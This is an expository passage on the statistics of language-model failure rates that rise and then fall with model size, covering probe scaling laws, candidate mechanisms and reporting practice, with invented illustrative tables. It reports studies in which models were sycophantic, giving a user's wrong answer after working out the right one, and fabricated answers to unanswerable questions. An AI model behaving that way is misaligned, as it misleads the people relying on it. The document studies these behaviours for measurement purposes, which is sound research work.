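Fitting a curve can still work. The best example concerns safety probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect things such as harmful requests or false statements. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models from five families, using six datasets with up to a million labelled examples each. They measured probe error, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example (such as a false statement) below a random negative one, which is 0.5 for a probe that guesses.

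For the task of spotting false statements, the error fell from 0.18 on Qwen2.5 0.5B to 0.056 on the 72B. A power law with two constants fitted all seven sizes:

probe error = 0.15 / N^0.22 (with N in billions)

Each doubling of size cuts the error by about 14%. R² was 0.94, and no model was more than 0.012 from the fitted line. The fit left five degrees of freedom, so a wrong formula could well have fitted poorly.

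Wu and Wei also checked how many sizes they had needed, by refitting the law to every run of neighbouring sizes.

| Neighbouring sizes in the fit | Largest size / smallest size | Exponents obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 to 3.1 | −0.08 to 0.57 |
| 3 | 4.3 to 6.2 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| 4 | 9.5 to 15.4 | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| 5 | 21 to 30 | 0.18 to 0.24 |
| 6 | 47 to 66 | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| 7 | 147 | 0.22 |

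With only two neighbouring sizes, doubling the size would appear to raise the error by 6% or cut it by a third, depending on which two were tested. With three or more sizes, every fit had the right direction, but the exponent became stable only with about four sizes spanning a factor of ten.

The exponent from Qwen2.5 didn't carry over to other families, so an exponent fitted to one family is a poor guide to another. Doubling model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, 0.79 in Gemma 4, 0.89 in OLMo 3 and 0.93 in Ministral 3. OLMo 3 has only two sizes and Ministral 3 only three, and their exponents fall within the range produced by equally short runs of Qwen2.5 sizes, so those two families may not differ from Qwen2.5. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 improve faster than any comparable run of Qwen2.5 sizes.

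The law was also useful for forecasting. Wu and Wei fitted it to the smallest three or more models of a family and predicted the error of the next size up. The prediction was within 25% of the measured error in 72% of 72 cases, compared with 49% when assuming no change from the largest fitted model. The law's advantage was greater for models much larger than the fitted ones. When fitted to only the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models of Qwen2.5, it predicted the 7B model's error no better than assuming no change. For the 32B and 72B models, its predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for assuming no change.

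This is good evidence that something measured across a released family can follow a simple law. But probe error is easier to fit than most failure rates in this field. Wu and Wei trained every probe by the same procedure, used 36,000 test examples and averaged three seeds, and a probe can't decline to answer. The main results also came from base models, which lack the chat training that shapes fabrication and refusals. When the researchers probed the chat versions of Qwen2.5, the laws fitted to the base models overestimated the error in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average. The chat models followed a similar law of their own, so base and chat models need separate fits. The error only fell as size increased, so the study offers no evidence about fitting a peak.

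### When a fit is defensible

A two-constant power law seems worth fitting to a failure rate that only rises or only falls with model size when there are at least four sizes that span a factor of ten and share a training recipe, release and precision. This threshold comes mostly from one task in one model family, so it is better treated as a minimum than as a guarantee. Including a floor, the rate at which the curve levels off, adds a third constant and needs at least one more size.

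Fitting a peak takes many more sizes. A curve with one break needs at least seven to leave any data for checking the fit, and these should include at least three on each side of the turn. Hardly any released family meets these requirements, but researchers who train their own small models can choose sizes that do.

Researchers should choose the formula before they see the results, since someone who tries five formulas will usually find one that fits. It also helps to refit the curve with each size left out in turn. If dropping one model moves the peak from 30B to 100B, the estimated position of the peak depends heavily on that model.

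The most convincing check is to fit the curve without the largest model, write down the failure rate it predicts for that model, and then compare the prediction with the measured rate. The prediction should also be more accurate than assuming that the largest model has the same rate as the next largest, because neighbouring sizes often have similar rates anyway.

A curve can fit the original Qwen3 models closely and still fail this check. Their lowest fabrication rates were 57.44% at 4B, 27.48% at 8B and 20.63% at 14B. A power law fits these three points with an R² of 0.97 and predicts 9.8% at 32B. Adding a floor makes the fit exact and changes the prediction to 17.9%. The measured rate was 21.03%, so assuming that the 32B would match the 14B would have been more accurate than using either formula. Both formulas may have missed because Alibaba fine-tuned the 32B differently from the smaller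 models, but that could not have been detected from the three fitted points.

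## Testing explanations of the peak

Fitting a formula to a peak doesn't explain why a middle-sized model fails most. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and most of them can produce the same curve. So a useful test checks something else that the mechanism predicts, such as which questions the middle-sized model gets wrong, or what happens to the curve when the prompt changes.

### An easier task inside the real one

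Wei and colleagues suggested that each contest task contains a "distractor task", an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. A small model can do neither task, so it guesses. A middle-sized model does the distractor task well, so it fails more often than it would by guessing. A large model does the real task instead. They called this hypothesis speculative and did not test it.

The distractor-task hypothesis predicts that a model will fail more than half the time on a task with two options, as PaLM 62B did on Negation QA. If the questions were merely too hard for the model, it should fail about half the time. The hypothesis also predicts that failures will cluster on items where the model can answer the easier distractor question correctly.

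The obvious test is to measure the distractor task separately at every size. Wei and colleagues warn that this would be imperfect because the two tasks may also affect performance jointly. *Beyond Positive Scaling* still tried a similar test for negation. One of its questions asks what lizards do not have, with the options "tail" and "song". The distractor task is to answer as if the "not" were missing.

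The researchers measured the share of original, un-negated questions that each model got right (t). They also measured how well it told original questions from negated ones, and rescaled this so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1 (s). If a model either ignores the "not" or reverses its answer, then

failure rate = t(1 − s) + (1 − t)s.

When s is 0, the failure rate equals t, so a model that knows more about lizards fails more often. Once s passes one half, more knowledge lowers the failure rate. The next table applies the formula to three sizes of GPT-3, with and without a hint in the prompt, and sets s to zero where a model did worse than guessing.

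| GPT-3 | 1.3B | 6.7B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions answered correctly | 47% | 61% | 76% |
| Failure rate without the hint, predicted | 47% | 61% | 73% |
| Failure rate without the hint, measured | 46% | 64% | 67% |
| Failure rate with the hint, predicted | 47% | 61% | 42% |
| Failure rate with the hint, measured | 53% | 65% | 49% |

The formula correctly predicts that the failure rate only rises over these sizes without the hint, but rises and then falls with it. Its predictions are off by up to 7 points, which is unremarkable with 100 questions. However, the researchers drew those questions from a set where larger models did better on the original versions, which partly built in the rise. The 175B model's 49% is also no better than guessing, so the fall doesn't show that the model had mastered negation.

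The same paper also labels the GPT-3 Text Series, a set of models with further training, as U-shaped, which is easy to misread. Without a hint, the failure rate rises from 47% at 1.3B to 69% at 175B, then falls to 44% and 29% in two later versions. Those versions also have 175B parameters, according to the model details that Zhou and colleagues collected, so the whole decrease comes from changes in training.

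The best evidence for the distractor account is an experiment that changed the training data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on sentences about whether something was good or bad, and varied the share of examples that contained "not". After one pass through the data, the failure rate on sentences with "not" rose with model size when they made up 0.01% of examples, rose and then fell at 0.1%, and fell without first rising at 1%. After three passes, the failure rate at 0.01% also rose and then fell.

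This is what you would expect if models learn a common pattern before a rare exception to it, and larger models learn the exception sooner. It also means the peak's position depends on how often the exception appears in training, so the failure rate could peak at a different model size with different data. The experiment used small models and one artificial task, and nobody has run a similar experiment on the other contest tasks.

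### A failure that takes ability

A model can't leak a detail from a long document if it can't find the detail. For failures like this, a simple model of the failure rate is

failure rate = c(N) × (1 − s(N)),

where c is the chance that a model with N parameters is able to commit the failure, and s is the chance that it avoids the failure when it could commit it. Both can rise steadily with size and still produce a peak, as in these invented values:

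| | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able to commit the failure, c | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Avoids it, s | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Failure rate, c(1 − s) | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.19 |

To find the turning point, differentiate with respect to size and set the slope to zero:

c′(1 − s) − cs′ = 0, so c′/c = s′/(1 − s).

The left side is the proportional growth rate of the ability to fail, and the right side is the proportional rate at which the unavoided share, 1 − s, shrinks. The failure rate rises while the left side is larger and falls once the right side is larger. For separate model sizes, the same condition compares the ratios between one size and the next. From the smallest size to the second, c triples while 1 − s shrinks by a factor of only 1.06, so failures become more common. From the second to the third, c grows by a factor of 1.5 but 1 −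 s shrinks by a factor of 1.8, so failures become less common.

The formula can match any set of failure rates because it has two unknown values at every size. To test it, a researcher has to measure c separately, such as by instructing each model to commit the failure on purpose. A researcher can also test it by changing the task's difficulty. If a harder version delays the growth of c more than the growth of s, the peak should move to a larger size, and a weak model should fail *less* often on the harder version.

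*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (Chang, 2026) reports a result of this kind for sycophancy. Chang gave OpenAI models school maths problems along with a wrong answer that the user claimed to have calculated, and counted a response as sycophantic if its final answer matched the user's. On the 100 problems with the longest solutions, GPT-3.5 was never sycophantic, while GPT-5.1 was sycophantic 8% of the time. On 500 generally easier problems, GPT-3.5's rate was 24% to 32%. Chang argues that a model has to construct a plausible route to the user's answer, which GPT-3.5 can't do on hard problems.

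The contrast fits the two-factor formula, but it is weak evidence about model size. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1 belong to different generations, and OpenAI changed much more than the parameter count between them. The hard problems also show only a rise, with no peak.

The figures for the easier problems also depend heavily on the setup. The 24% to 32% come from runs in which a second model judged each answer and could send it back for another attempt. In the same table, GPT-3.5's rate is 0% in another judged run, and 68% and 87% with ordinary prompts and no judge. The 0% on hard problems is more consistent, since GPT-3.5 had the same rate with three different judges and with a prompt telling it to trust its own result over the user's.

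Chang's own reading of GPT-5.1's eight failures fits his explanation poorly. The model typically worked out the right answer, noted that the user was wrong, and then gave the user's answer. Copying a number takes little ability and involves little rationalisation. A more direct test would be to ask models of every size in one family to argue for the wrong answer, and check whether convincing arguments become common over the same sizes as sycophancy does.

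### Small models that decline

A peak in wrong answers can appear because small models decline to answer, middle-sized models answer wrongly and large models answer correctly, as with the three invented models at the start. The rate of wrong answers is the share of questions answered times the error rate among those answered. This is the ability formula with the share answered in place of c and the error rate in place of 1 − s.

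Dividing the wrong answers by the number of questions answered is a useful start, but it doesn't fully separate errors from refusals. A model that answers only 30 questions out of 100 has probably picked easier ones, so its error rate on those 30 may understate how often it would fail on the rest. A better procedure is to

1. label every response as right, wrong, declined or unusable, and plot all four as shares of all items;
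2. repeat the sweep with a prompt that requires an answer;
3. include both answerable and unanswerable questions, to distinguish a model that recognises gaps in its knowledge from one that declines a lot in general.

If declined questions caused the peak, it should disappear in the second step, as the invented models' peak did when every declined question counted as a failure.

Zhou and colleagues provide good evidence for the first half of this account. They found that, among answers that weren't correct, the share that were wrong rather than avoidant rose strongly with scale. They call this "ultracrepidarianism", which means giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. But they didn't find the later fall in wrong answers that a peak requires.

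Their results also suggest that "declining" overstates what small models do. When models without instruction training avoided a question, their output was often something nobody could interpret as an answer. Instruction-trained models avoided fewer questions overall, but when they did, they more often admitted that they didn't know. If the smallest model in a sweep scores well because its output is unusable, the later rise in failure rate is weak evidence that larger models are less cautious. The procedure above therefore gives unusable responses their own label.

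The usual form of the abstention account doesn't explain Llama 3.1's fabrication peak. The documents contain no right answer to Roig's trap questions, so the 405B model can't do better by knowing more. Any answer is a fabrication, so the fabrication rate is the share of trap questions a model answers. The peak therefore means that the 70B declined less often than both the 8B and the 405B, but this doesn't explain why it did.

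*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models declined to answer when they should, using 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises or missing details. Averaged over the datasets, the rate differed very little between Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B. An average could hide changes in opposite directions, and the model that judged the responses, Llama 3.1 8B, was right on only 88% of a hand-labelled sample. Still, the result counts against a general tendency for Llama models to decline least at 70B, so Roig's peak may be specific to questions about long documents.

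Models of similar size can also differ greatly in how often they decline:

- In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. Llama therefore declined about 31% of the time and Gemma less than 3%.
- *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave models 270 coding requests that no program could satisfy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B hallucinated on 68% and refused 14%, while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B hallucinated on 37% and refused 47%.

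These gaps are as large as many of the peaks in this field, and parameter count can't explain them. Training is a more likely cause. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models with reasoning fine-tuning were on average 24% worse at abstaining than their counterparts without it. So even if differences in how often models decline to answer explain a peak, those differences may come from the developer's fine-tuning.

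A researcher with access to the weights can check whether a model leans towards answering or refusing before it writes anything. For each question, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, took the model's score for the most likely first token of an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely first token of a refusal such as "I don't know". If this margin is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. Across ten models from 3B to 14B, the sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of unanswerable questions.

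The margin can separate two reasons for a rise in wrong answers. A middle-sized model may be more inclined to answer both answerable and unanswerable questions, in which case the margins for both rise together. Or it may be worse at distinguishing the two types, in which case their margins overlap more. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models in a family were generally better at distinguishing them, but they tested only two sizes per family, so they couldn't have found a peak.

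More capable models can also decline to answer more often. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, asked models to reject invalid claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. GPT-5.2 failed to reject 80% of them, compared with 25% for GPT-4 Turbo, mainly because GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" on 92% of the questions. This again compares model generations, not sizes, but it shows why the label "declined" has to stay separate. On a test that counts hedging as failure, more abstention would raise the failure rate.

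### Longer answers

Larger models may write longer answers, and every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. If an answer has L steps and each has an independent chance e of a fatal error, then

failure rate = 1 − (1 − e)^L.

Suppose a small model takes 4 steps with a 6% chance of error at each, a middle one takes 12 steps at 4%, and a large one takes 16 steps at 1%. Their failure rates are 22%, 39% and 15%. The middle model is more accurate at each step than the small one, but it fails more often because it takes three times as many steps.

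*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* tested whether shorter answers help. The study ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks and picked out 115 on which models of up to 10B did better than models of 70B or more. It then gave these problems to three small and four large models with three kinds of prompt: the original, one that asked for a brief response, and one that asked for the answer alone. The table gives failure rates, converted from accuracies.

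| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.6% | 59.8% | 44.2 points |
| Brief | 18.7% | 33.5% | 14.8 points |
| Answer only | 30.5% | 38.3% | 7.8 points |

Asking for brevity cut the large models' median response from 197 tokens to 78 and their failure rate by 26 points. The same request made the small models slightly worse. This looks like strong evidence that length causes the failures, and the study presents it that way, though it calls its estimate of the effect an upper bound because the four large models had an unusually wide gap to begin with.

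The way the problems were selected is another reason to expect a smaller benefit from the brief prompt. The study chose the 115 problems because large models had failed on them with the original prompt, then used that prompt, with the same deterministic settings, as the baseline. Some of those failures were presumably due to quirks of the prompt's wording, so almost any new prompt would have helped the large models. Testing a reworded prompt that didn't ask for brevity would have measured this effect. The study also didn't try the brief prompt on the other 1,370 problems, where it might have caused new failures.

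The brief prompt also changed the answer format. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the original prompt was the question followed by "Answer:", while the brief prompt included an instruction to give the letter and one sentence of explanation. Responses were limited to 512 tokens, and the scoring program marked a response wrong if it couldn't find a letter. Some large models may therefore have been able to answer correctly but been marked wrong because the program couldn't read their answers. In a random sample of 200 responses, the program extracted 98.5% correctly, but unreadable answers would be more common among problems chosen for their high failure rates.

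The results by benchmark fit this concern. The gap fell from 71.4 to 18.8 points on ARC-Easy, which is multiple choice. It barely changed on BoolQ, from 23.5 to 24.3 points, where the original prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No". GSM8K provides the best evidence for an effect of length, since the brief prompt didn't specify a new answer format there. The gap on GSM8K went from 13.1 points in favour of small models to 7.7 in favour of large ones, but only 13 of the selected problems came from that benchmark.

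Pooling the families makes the result harder to apply to a size sweep. The large group included DeepSeek 67B, which solved only 8% to 35% of the selected problems, depending on the benchmark, while the small group had no DeepSeek model. A weak family in only one group can look like an effect of size. The paper's two lists of the seven models also differ. For example, one includes Qwen2.5 3B where the other has Qwen2.5 0.5B. The main comparison left out models between 10B and 70B, so the study may help explain why failures might rise with size, but not why they would peak in the middle.

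To test whether answer length causes a peak, a researcher could sample many answers to each question from one model and compare the failure rates of the long and short ones. This holds model size and question difficulty fixed. If longer answers to the same question don't fail more often, length is unlikely to explain the difference between sizes. The same comparison would be worth making on Gemma 3, whose largest model sometimes adds a warning before complying with a harmful request.

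### Double descent

Error also rises and then falls with model size in double descent. As the number of parameters grows, error on new data first falls, then climbs to a peak, and then falls again. The peak comes near the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly.

Linear regression shows why. Suppose the data have n examples with independent, normally distributed inputs and noise of variance σ². A model with p parameters is fitted by least squares, choosing the smallest weights when many solutions fit exactly. The error that comes from fitting the noise is

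σ² × p / (n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1,

σ² × n / (p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1.

With 100 examples, this error is about σ² at 50 parameters, 10σ² at 90, and about σ² again at 200. Near 100 parameters, essentially only one set of weights fits every example, including the noise, and those weights are usually extreme. With many more parameters, many sets of weights fit the examples exactly, and the fit with the smallest weights is much less erratic. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described the general pattern in 2019, and Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues soon found it in deep neural networks, especially when some training labels were wrong.

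Double descent probably doesn't explain peaks in large language models. Developers usually train these models on far more text than the models could fit exactly. Llama 3.1 had about 1,900 training tokens per parameter at 8B, 210 at 70B and 39 at 405B. All three are far from one token per parameter, but the 405B is the closest, so double descent would be more likely there than at 70B. Double descent should also raise the pretraining loss, which normally falls smoothly with size, and affect many tasks at once, but Llama 3.1's errors in finding facts fell with each increase in size while fabrication peaked.

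Fine-tuning may be an exception, since it uses much less data, which a model may come close to memorising. But even an 8B model presumably has far more parameters than there are fine-tuning examples, which would put every size beyond the peak. Anyone who suspects double descent can check whether the failure rate peaks at the size where the training error first approaches zero. Researchers who train their own models can also add training data, which should move the peak to a larger size.

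### Why one curve fits several explanations

In all of these explanations except double descent, something that makes failure more likely grows with size, while something else makes it less likely. Each row below reproduces the three invented models' failure rates of 18%, 32% and 19%, up to rounding.

| Explanation | What grows, from small to large | What shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | able to commit the failure: 20%, 60%, 90% | doesn't avoid it: 90%, 53%, 21% |
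| Abstention | questions answered: 30%, 80%, 95% | wrong when answering: 60%, 40%, 20% |
| Answer length | steps: 4, 10, 15 | errors per step: 4.8%, 3.8%, 1.4% |

Each explanation has six adjustable values and only three failure rates to match, so a good fit is no evidence for any explanation. The distractor formula is just as flexible, since its first term, t(1 − s), is the ability formula with "knows the answer to the easier question" in place of "able to commit the failure". Testing more sizes doesn't solve the problem, because each new size adds one failure rate and two unknown values. The only solution is to measure one of the columns separately.

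Reading individual failures is of limited help in explaining the peak. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a response may fail an exact-match test because the answer key lacks a valid alternative, so the cause can't be determined from the failure alone. More than one mechanism may also affect the same family. For example, refusals may keep the smallest model's failure rate low while a distractor raises the middle model's.

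Changing the prompt can also affect several mechanisms at once. An instruction to answer in ten words leaves little room for caveats, so it may reduce abstention as well as length. A worked example may point the model away from a distractor, but it also shows the expected format. Researchers should apply any such change at every size and record the share of questions answered, the length of the answers and the number of unusable responses. If the peak disappears under a length limit but the smallest model has also stopped declining to answer, the experiment hasn't separated the effect of length from that of abstention.

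## Reporting the curve descriptively

A researcher who can't explain why a middle-sized model fails most can still publish a useful result. A descriptive report gives each tested model's failure rate and the differences between the models, in enough detail for someone else to check them. It doesn't make claims about the cause or estimate the rate at untested sizes.

### The reporting table

Heron 2, an invented family, has six chat models. A researcher gives four of them the same 500 trap questions, whose answers are not in the supplied documents. Any response other than declining to answer counts as a failure.

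| Model | Failures / items | Failure rate | 95% interval | Precision | Tested in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heron-2-1b-chat-0926 | not tested | | | | |
| heron-2-3b-chat-0926 | 90 / 500 | 18.0% | 14.9% to 21.6% | 16 bits | 2–4 November |
| heron-2-7b-chat-0926 | 104 / 500 | 20.8% | 17.5% to 24.6% | 16 bits | 2–4 November |
| heron-2-14b-chat-0926 | 150 / 500 | 30.0% | 26.1% to 34.2% | 16 bits | 2–4 November |
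| heron-2-32b-chat-0926 | 105 / 500 | 21.0% | 17.7% to 24.8% | 16 bits | 2–4 November |
| heron-2-120b-chat-0926 | not tested | | | | |

The researcher left out the 1B model because most of its replies in a pilot were unusable, and the 120B model because it didn't fit in memory at 16 bits. Without these two rows and the reasons, a reader couldn't tell whether the researcher had dropped sizes because they didn't fit the pattern.

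General reporting standards cover most of the columns. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests in AI developers' model reports, calls for the exact model version, the number of runs and a numerical measure of uncertainty, not just an unlabelled error bar on a graph. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared format for storing test results, has fields for the serving software, the generation settings and the time of each result, plus a file for the individual answers. Settings that are the same for every model can go in the caption.

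Many papers omit basic details of how they tested models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found that only 18.4% of the full texts they checked gave the date of testing. Of the full texts that tested models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor's checklist also includes which model in a family the researchers chose and why.

### Differences between adjacent sizes

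The second table compares each model with the next larger one, and the smallest with the largest. It uses the paired standard error from the discussion of noise, because all four models answered the same questions.

| Comparison | Only the larger fails | Only the smaller fails | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B to 7B | 52 | 38 | +2.8 points | −0.9 to +6.5 |
| 7B to 14B | 84 | 38 | +9.2 points | +4.9 to +13.5 |
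| 14B to 32B | 35 | 80 | −9.0 points | −13.1 to −4.9 |
| 3B to 32B (smallest to largest) | 57 | 42 | +3.0 points | −0.9 to +6.9 |

The two columns of counts let a reader recalculate the intervals. They also show that models with similar failure counts can fail on different questions. The 3B and 7B are only 14 failures apart, but they disagree on 90 questions. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) recommends reporting both numbers. In its 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, the typical share of items on which the two disagreed was about five times the typical difference in accuracy.

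Making four comparisons increases the probability that at least one difference will look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs without correction. At least one pair looked significantly different in 19% of the simulations. With six real models of about 7B parameters, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 after. For the four Heron 2 comparisons, dividing the 5% significance level by four raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.5 standard errors. The differences on either side of the 14B model are 4.2 and 4.3 standard errors, so both remain significant.

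Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing test results, suggests putting the difference, its interval, the p-value and the number of items into one sentence. A result paragraph for Heron 2 can follow the same idea, with the intervals doing the work of the p-values:

> Of the four Heron 2 chat models tested, the 14B failed most often, answering 150 of 500 trap questions (30.0%, 95% interval 26.1% to 34.2%). Its failure rate was 9.2 points higher than the 7B's (4.9 to 13.5) and 9.0 points higher than the 32B's (4.9 to 13.1). The intervals for the differences between the 3B and the 7B (2.8 points, −0.9 to 6.5) and between the 3B and the 32B (3.0 points, −0.9 to 6.9) include zero. All four models ran at 16 bits between 2 and 4 November 2026. The sweep left out the 1B, whose pilot replies were mostly unusable, and the 120B, which did not fit in memory. The models may differ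 in training as well as size.

### Plotting the points

Model size belongs on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. A linear axis crowds the small models together at the left, where they are hard to tell apart. The axis also affects how steep each part of the curve looks, though neither version shows the "true" slope. In Llama 3.1, fabrication rose by 9.5 points from 8B to 70B and fell by 23 points from 70B to 405B. The rise looks more than twice as steep as the fall on a linear axis, because the first step takes up only 16% of the width, but the fall looks three times as steep as the rise on a logarithmic axis.

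A missing size can hide the pattern. Without the 14B model, the Heron 2 failure rates are 18.0%, 20.8% and 21.0%, which look like a slight rise that levels off. So it helps to mark untested sizes on the axis, with no point above them.

The plot should show each point with its interval and no smooth curve through the points, because four sizes are too few to determine the curve's shape. Even straight lines between the points suggest failure rates at sizes that weren't tested. For example, the line from 14B to 32B passes through about 25% at 21B, where there is no model. If the plot is hard to read without lines, thin dashed ones are acceptable, with a caption that describes them as a guide for the eye.

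Starting the vertical axis above zero exaggerates the peak. The 14B's failure rate is 1.4 times the 7B's, but if the axis starts at 15%, its point sits 2.6 times as high. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (2019) found this exaggeration in line charts as well as bar charts, and a visible break in the axis didn't reliably correct it. Zero is the safest default starting point. The top of the axis can sit just above the highest interval, because rates of 1% to 4% would look almost identical on a scale that runs to 100%. A second panel showing the differences between adjacent model sizes, with a line at zero, makes small changes visible without distorting the rates.

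### ARBOR's three sizes of Qwen3

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, come close to this standard in a comparison of Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 32B. They gave all three models the same logic puzzles, planning problems and rounds of the 24 Game (combining four numbers to make 24), with 80 to 88 questions of each kind. A language model labelled every step of the written reasoning. A program then tracked what each model had established so far, and fixed rules flagged eleven types of failure. One type, Derive-after-Prune, is reasoning from a hypothesis that the model had already rejected. The rates are failures per 100 reasoning steps, so they don't show how many questions a model got wrong.

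Their plot gives each size its own point, with an interval that reflects the choice of problems, and has no fitted curve. Their table gives a separate change for each step up in size, as an elasticity:

elasticity = ln(new rate / old rate) / ln(new size / old size)

For Derive-after-Prune, the elasticity from 1.7B to 8B was −0.45. The 8B model is 4.7 times as large, and 4.7 to the power −0.45 is 0.50, so the rate halved. The next table converts six of the eleven types the same way, with 95% intervals in brackets.

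| Failure type | Change, 1.7B to 8B | Change, 8B to 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Derive-after-Prune | −50% (−59 to −39) | −22% (−34 to −9) |
| False Rejection (drops a workable hypothesis for a false reason) | −52% (−66 to −32) | −22% (−46 to +7) |
| Infeasible Derivation (derives something the established facts rule out) | −36% (−44 to −27) | 0% (−12 to +13) |
| Premature Finalization (commits to an answer its own results contradict) | −33% (−58 to +5) | −18% (−46 to +23) |
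| Branch Abandonment (leaves a hypothesis that could still work) | −2% (−21 to +22) | +9% (−10 to +32) |
| Subgoal Abandonment (drops an achievable subgoal for good) | +57% (+2 to +149) | +3% (−31 to +49) |

From 1.7B to 8B, five of the eleven failure types became clearly rarer and Subgoal Abandonment became more common. From 8B to 32B, only Derive-after-Prune changed clearly. No type clearly rose and then fell. A single slope across all three sizes would not have shown that most of the improvement came between 1.7B and 8B.

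Li and colleagues call most of the remaining groups flat, but some of the intervals are too wide to support that description. They say Premature Finalization "does not change" from 1.7B to 8B, but the estimate is a fall of a third. False Rejection has the same estimated fall from 8B to 32B as Derive-after-Prune, only with a wider interval. The description is best supported for Infeasible Derivation in the second step, where the data rule out a change of more than about 13% in either direction. The full table has 22 intervals, so about one would exclude zero by chance if nothing changed, and the interval for Subgoal Abandonment only just excludes it.

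The comparison also skips the 0.6B, 4B and 14B models, so it can't show a reversal at 14B. The researchers balanced the questions by how often the 8B had solved them. On a task that the 8B usually solves, this over-represents its failures, some of which were bad luck, and could make it look worse than the models on either side of it. The researchers also write that "scale lowers" several rates, although Alibaba fine-tuned the 32B differently from the two smaller models.

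Their outcome figures for the 24 Game show why a report should list every outcome. The figures cover all 4,086 attempts at each model size, and the last row is the remainder after subtracting the other three rows.

| 24 Game, share of attempts | 1.7B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.8% | 78.0% | 78.8% |
| Ran out of tokens | 6.4% | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Unusable answer | 12.1% | 10.8% | 14.8% |
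| Wrong answer | 0.7% | 4.2% | 0.7% |

Wrong answers rise sixfold and then return to their starting level. The scoring program counts an expression as unusable if it doesn't use exactly the four given numbers, and as wrong if it uses them but doesn't make 24. Wrong and unusable answers together make up 12.8%, 15.0% and 15.5%, with no peak. Reporting only the wrong answers would show a striking curve that depends on how the program sorts bad answers.

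### Weak and sound wordings

| Weak | Sound |
|---|---|
| Failures peak at 14B. | Of the four models tested, the 14B model failed most often. |
| Scaling from 7B to 14B increases failures. | The 14B's failure rate was 9.2 points higher than the 7B's (4.9 to 13.5). |
| Failures are flat from 3B to 7B. | The test did not resolve the difference between the 3B and the 7B (−0.9 to 6.5 points). |
| Large models overcome the problem. | The 32B failed less often than the 14B, but not clearly more or less often than the 3B. |
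| Mid-sized language models are the least reliable. | Among these Heron 2 models, the 14B did worst on trap questions about supplied documents. |

"Failures peak at 14B" is weak wording because it places the top of the curve at that size, and a 20B model, if one existed, might fail more often. Wording that names a cause is also weak, and Erfanian and colleagues sensibly declined to name one for the 7B bump in Qwen2.5-Coder.

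Overgeneralising, as in the last weak wording, is common. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts reporting tests of language models draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. *The Ignition Index* (2026) is a milder case. It measures how sharply a model's internal representations change from layer to layer, and reports a consistent pattern of "peak-then-decline" across all families. Its GPT-2 and Pythia results peak at a middle size. For Gemma 2 and Mamba, the larger model had the lower value, but the paper tested only two sizes of each, which is too few to show a peak. The results support a narrower claim, that the measure was highest at a middle size in both families with three or more sizes tested.

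### Correlations, slopes and labels

A rank correlation compares the order of the sizes with the order of their failure rates. It is +1 if the rate rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step. For Heron 2 it is +0.8, which most readers would take for a nearly steady rise. With seven sizes, a curve that rises five times and then drops slightly at the end can have a rank correlation of 0.96. A symmetrical peak, such as 10%, 25%, 40%, 25% and 10%, gives zero, so a reader could conclude that size and failure are unrelated.

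*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* reports a correlation of −0.388 between size and accuracy on the problems where large models did worse. Failure rate therefore correlates positively with size, but this is compatible with either a steady rise or a peak somewhere below the largest size. A single slope can't distinguish the two either. A writer can include either number in addition to the differences between adjacent sizes, as long as they present it as a summary. *Feedback That Backfires* does this by calling its line through six models descriptive.

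People can agree on every number and still disagree on a label such as "U-shaped". On Memo Trap, PaLM's failure rate fell by 9.2 points from 62B to 540B. Wei and colleagues called the curve U-shaped, while McKenzie and colleagues described the same change as a "slight uptick" in accuracy within a trend of inverse scaling.

Requiring a stated tolerance for the label seems worth the small trouble. *Two Lines*, Uri Simonsohn's paper on his test, points out that a U-shape implies only a change of direction, and by that definition a researcher only has to show that the rate truly rises and then truly falls. With enough test items, a rise and fall of half a point would qualify, which few readers would expect from the label. To set a tolerance, the researcher picks the smallest change that would matter to a user, states it before running the sweep, and uses the label only if the intervals for both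 the rise and the fall lie beyond it. Heron 2 passes with a tolerance of 4 points and narrowly fails with 5.

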